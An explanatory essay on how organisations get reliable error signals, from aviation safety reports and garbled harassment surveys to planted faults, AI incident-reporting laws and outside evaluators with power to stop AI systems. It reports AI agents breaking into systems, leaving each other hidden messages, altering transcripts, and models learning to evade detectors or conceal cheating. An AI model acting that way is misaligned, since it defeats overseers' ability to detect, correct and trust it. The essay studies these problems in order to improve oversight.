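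More reports can overwhelm the people who read them. NASA receives about 400 each working day, so two analysts screen every report within five working days and only some get a full analysis. Over 50 years, NASA has issued about one safety alert for every 280 reports. It can screen every report because the government pays for experienced analysts. A regulator that opened a similar channel without them would soon have a backlog.

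NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but it can't correct the problems pilots report or force anyone else to. When it passed on a report about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross, but it could have refused. The number of ASRS reports also can't be used to calculate how common a danger is, because pilots choose what to report.

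### Hiding complaints among automatic ones

Confidentiality is harder to keep when somebody acts on a single report. If a factory investigates a supervisor only after a worker complains about him, he can infer from an investigation that somebody on his team complained, even if he never sees the complaint. If he has threatened to punish his workers whenever anyone complains, they may all stay silent.

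*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) argues that an organisation whose supervisors may retaliate against people who complain must garble its response, which means sometimes acting when nobody has complained. Suppose one in ten teams at a factory has a complaint, and the factory investigates half of those teams and a tenth of the others. Only about 36 per cent of investigations then follow a complaint. The supervisor can't tell which ones, and he may retaliate against a worker who kept quiet, so silence protects her less.

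*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, the version published in 2019, warns that an organisation that responds too readily to complaints will stop receiving them. The 2014 paper suggests first getting people to complain, then increasing enforcement without making each intervention more revealing. The factory could begin by investigating 5 per cent of teams with a complaint and 1 per cent of those without, and later raise these rates to 50 and 10 per cent. At both stages, an investigation would reveal equally little about whether anyone had complained.

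Harsher punishment can make the problem worse. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser with several potential victims and finds that very heavy punishment can make the victims' reports almost uninformative and leave crime common. A supervisor who would lose everything if two workers accused him has a reason to abuse only one. That worker then has nobody to support her account, and may not come forward unless she expects others to do so.

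In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested garbling with workers at two clothing factories in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically hurt or sexually harassed them in the past year. For some workers, chosen at random, the survey recorded the answer as given. For others, it was set in advance to record two in every ten answers as "yes", whatever the worker said. Interviewers explained this before asking the questions, so workers knew that a recorded "yes" would not prove they had complained.

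| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Estimated from garbled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% |

If 77 of 1,000 workers want to report sexual harassment and the software automatically records "yes" for 200 of the 1,000, the survey will show about 262 "yes" answers, made up of the 200 automatic ones and about 62 from the other 800 workers. From that total, an analyst can subtract 200 and divide by 800 to recover the rate of 7.7 per cent. But only 77 of the 262 workers recorded as saying "yes", or 29 per cent, meant to complain. Fixing the number of automatic answers also makes the estimate more precise. If the software had instead given each worker a separate one-in-five chance of an automatic "yes", the number of automatic answers would typically have varied by about 13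 either way, which is a large error compared with 77 complaints.

Boudreau and colleagues found that garbling increased reports of physical harassment by 290 per cent, sexual harassment by 271 per cent and threats by 45 per cent. The first two figures are less precise than they look because the baseline rates in the basic survey group, 1.5 and 1.8 per cent, correspond to only six or seven workers. Compared with the rates among everyone who answered directly, garbling roughly tripled reports of both kinds of harassment. The increase itself is unlikely to be due to chance.

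The workers also seem to have understood the method, since more than nine in ten correctly answered both questions about how it worked. When interviewers asked a further sensitive question without garbling, they reported no more than other workers did, which suggests that they were responding to the garbling and not just to a reassuring script. Two simpler measures, friendly conversation before the questions and leaving out the names of supervisors and teams, had no clear overall effect.

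Boudreau and colleagues had no independent measure of harassment and assumed that nobody who said "yes" was lying, which is plausible given the stigma but untested. The experiment also did not test what happens when a factory acts on individual answers, because managers were to receive only overall results. A recorded "yes" with a 29 per cent chance of being a real complaint might justify training a supervisor or looking more closely at his team, but not dismissing him. The method works best for measuring how large a problem is and finding where to look.

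Companies commonly guard against false accusations by acting only when two people complain. In one calculation, only 8 per cent of teams with at least one worker willing to report sexual harassment had a second, so this rule would have ignored reports from the other 92 per cent. These figures overstate how isolated victims were, because the calculation covered about seven workers per team and the full teams had at least 15, but they still suggest that the rule would miss many cases.

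### Testing whether a channel works

A heartbeat is a signal that a device sends at regular intervals to show that it is working, so a missing beat serves as an error signal. Suppose an alarm system sends one beat a minute, and each has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost by accident. If every missed beat triggered a warning, operators would receive about 14 false warnings a day. If a warning required three missed beats in a row, they would receive a false one about every two years and would still learn of a real failure within about three minutes, whereas FirstEnergy's operators took almost an hour and a half to learn that their alarm system had failed.

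The heartbeat has to travel the whole path a real alarm would take. At FirstEnergy, a heartbeat that showed only that the computer was still receiving data would have been falsely reassuring. A better test would create a harmless alarm at the start of that path and check that it appeared on the operator's screen, although this could not show whether the operator was paying attention.

Airport security software tests screeners' attention by inserting a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns at once whether she caught or missed it. Screeners need this practice because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory search task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Planting more targets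 should reduce misses, although it may also make screeners more likely to raise false alarms.

Planted faults also let managers estimate how often faults are reported, which they need to know to interpret an absence of reports. If an AI company plants 100 harmful actions among the flags its reviewers read, and they catch 80, their detection rate for similar faults is about 80 per cent, and probably between 71 and 87 per cent. Anthropic's experiment with approval requests was a test of this kind.

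Planted faults can only test for problems that somebody has already thought of. An airport screener may get better at spotting the stock test images without getting better at finding a new kind of bomb, and a monitor may catch planted cheating but miss a method its designers never imagined. Searching old records can find real faults instead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed break-ins by its models, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three incidents involving its own models, and later a fourth.

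A random sample would almost certainly have missed these incidents. If each appeared in only one transcript, a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 3 per cent chance of including any. Random audits are good at finding common errors, such as a filter that wrongly discards one alert in 20. If an audit finds no errors in 300 discarded alerts, the true error rate among discarded alerts is probably below 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of a million discarded alerts would still be 10,000 errors.

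### Independent measurements

Testing a channel with faults that the people on it already recognise won't reveal a blind spot they all share, but a second source of evidence might. In the earlier hierarchy example, six handovers that each passed on 90 per cent of the information delivered 53 per cent of it. If a report of a serious fault has a 53 per cent chance of getting through such a chain, three independent routes would all fail about 10 per cent of the time (0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47), so the report would get through about 90 per cent of the time.

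That figure depends on the routes failing independently. If a single cause blocks or clears all three routes half the time, the chance falls to about 71 per cent. If this always happens, the chance is 53 per cent, and the extra routes add nothing. Before the Challenger launch, news of the O-ring damage could have reached Arnold Aldrich by several routes, but they were not independent, because the booster project's view of the erosion affected more than one of them.

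Adding routes also adds false alarms. If each of three routes has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 3 per cent. Requiring two routes to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but cuts the chance of detecting a fault to about 54 per cent, hardly better than a single route. When only one route raises an alarm, a second check that takes little effort is usually a better response than waiting for another alarm.

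A checker's independence depends on how it works and who controls it, as well as on its equipment. For software whose failure could kill astronauts, NASA uses a checking team with its own methods, managers and budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for AI. They also propose that the monitoring system, never the AI agent itself, should keep the record of the agent's actions. This would guard against altered transcripts like those from the Hugging Face breach.

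### Detectors outside the training process

For AI models, independence also means keeping some detectors out of training. Baker and colleagues found that training can teach a model to evade any detector that affects its score. The developer therefore withholds a useful error signal from training so that people can continue to trust it.

A developer who keeps a detector out of training can still favour concealment by using the detector to choose between models. Suppose one version of a model cheats on 8 per cent of tasks, always openly, while another cheats on 12 per cent but hides two-thirds of its cheating. The detector flags 8 per cent of tasks for the first and 4 per cent for the second, so the developer releases the second, which cheats more. Repeated choices of this kind would have much the same effect as training against the detector.

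Chance adds a smaller bias. If ten versions all cheat on 10 per cent of tasks and the developer tests each on 200 tasks, the lowest measured rate will typically be a little under 7 per cent. A fresh test of the chosen version would correct this error, but not the concealment. To detect concealed cheating, the developer needs a detector that works differently, such as a check of files that the model can't alter, and should use it rarely.

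### Reporting laws and whistleblowers

A company can have accurate error signals and still keep them from the public. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents. The table shows their main rules as of December 2026. The EU column covers general-purpose models that the law classifies as posing systemic risk.

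| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| General deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
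| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | Special rules for staff who handle serious safety risks | General state labour law | EU whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors and others |

California also requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers there must give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and update them each month on the investigation. Without these updates, employees may conclude that nobody reads their reports.

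Reporting deadlines can shorten only the delay between finding an incident and reporting it. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare access after discovering it. A 15-day limit would have halved that delay, and a 72-hour limit would have shortened it by 27 days. Neither would have reduced the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the access. A deadline that starts at discovery may also give a company a reason not to search its records thoroughly.

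The state laws would probably not have covered the Medicare access. California's definition of a reportable incident includes deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. New York's amended law closely follows this definition. The agent that entered the Medicare portal injured nobody. Even if the incident had qualified, the Australian agency would not have learned of the security flaw in its website from a report to California officials.

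A narrow definition of a reportable incident spares regulators many trivial reports, but it also excludes the reports of near misses that aviation safety depends on. The crew's report of narrowly missing the mountain in 1974 could have saved Flight 514, even though the near miss harmed nobody. A voluntary, confidential channel for AI incidents without victims could supplement the compulsory one, with people to read and sort the reports.

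Whistleblower protection covers staff who know about a problem that their company won't disclose. California's special rules apply to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A researcher who was working on something else when they noticed agents leaving each other messages might not qualify, although the state's general law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking. Europe's directive covers a wider range of people but focuses on breaches of the law, so it may not help someone worried about a danger that no law forbids. These protections mostly take effect after the company has retaliated, when the employee may already have lost their job and must argue about the reason.

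### Outsiders with access and the power to stop

An evaluator who works inside an AI company doesn't have to wait for a report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. An evaluator with this access might have connected the message board that one OpenAI team saw in May with the security alert in June. METR's six-day investigation showed that outsiders with access can learn a lot, but it began after the damage had occurred.

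Access would have been less useful on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff read the alert and decided that the test need not stop. An evaluator could have disagreed with them, but the pledges, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe them, include no power to overrule the company. Their paper proposes three tests of control:

- **Authority:** a named person inside the company can stop a training run, a release or an agent, and answers for allowing it to continue.
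- **Independence:** someone outside checks the decision, does not depend on the company for pay, and can do something if they disagree.
- **Time:** the checks finish while stopping can still change the result.

Embedded evaluators would partly meet the test of independence. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank can't stop paying a supervisor who annoys it, and a supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders. They propose paying evaluators from a fund shared by all the companies and giving them a contractual power to halt a short list of actions, such as letting agents work outside a sandbox. As a first step, they ask companies only to publish who holds which powers.

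Under the test of time, each company would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. The paper accepts that neither number shows whether a model is safe, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. It puts more weight on whether a company starts its next model before dealing with what it learned from the last, and suggests that companies commit in advance to finishing certain checks before starting the next one.

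The proposal is untested, and three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they stand to benefit if companies adopt something like it. Its appendix lists 50 older safeguards, from football referees to ship quarantines, which the paper calls "principles, not proof". A power to stop has the same threshold problem as an alarm.

Having the power to stop a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to show that somebody has either used the power to stop or tested it in front of independent observers. Such a drill tests a control system's regulator in the way that a planted fault tests its sensor. It could show that the person in charge can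 reach the right engineers in the middle of the night and that the agents do stop, but not that she would give the order when a valuable release was at stake and the chance of disaster was only 1 per cent.
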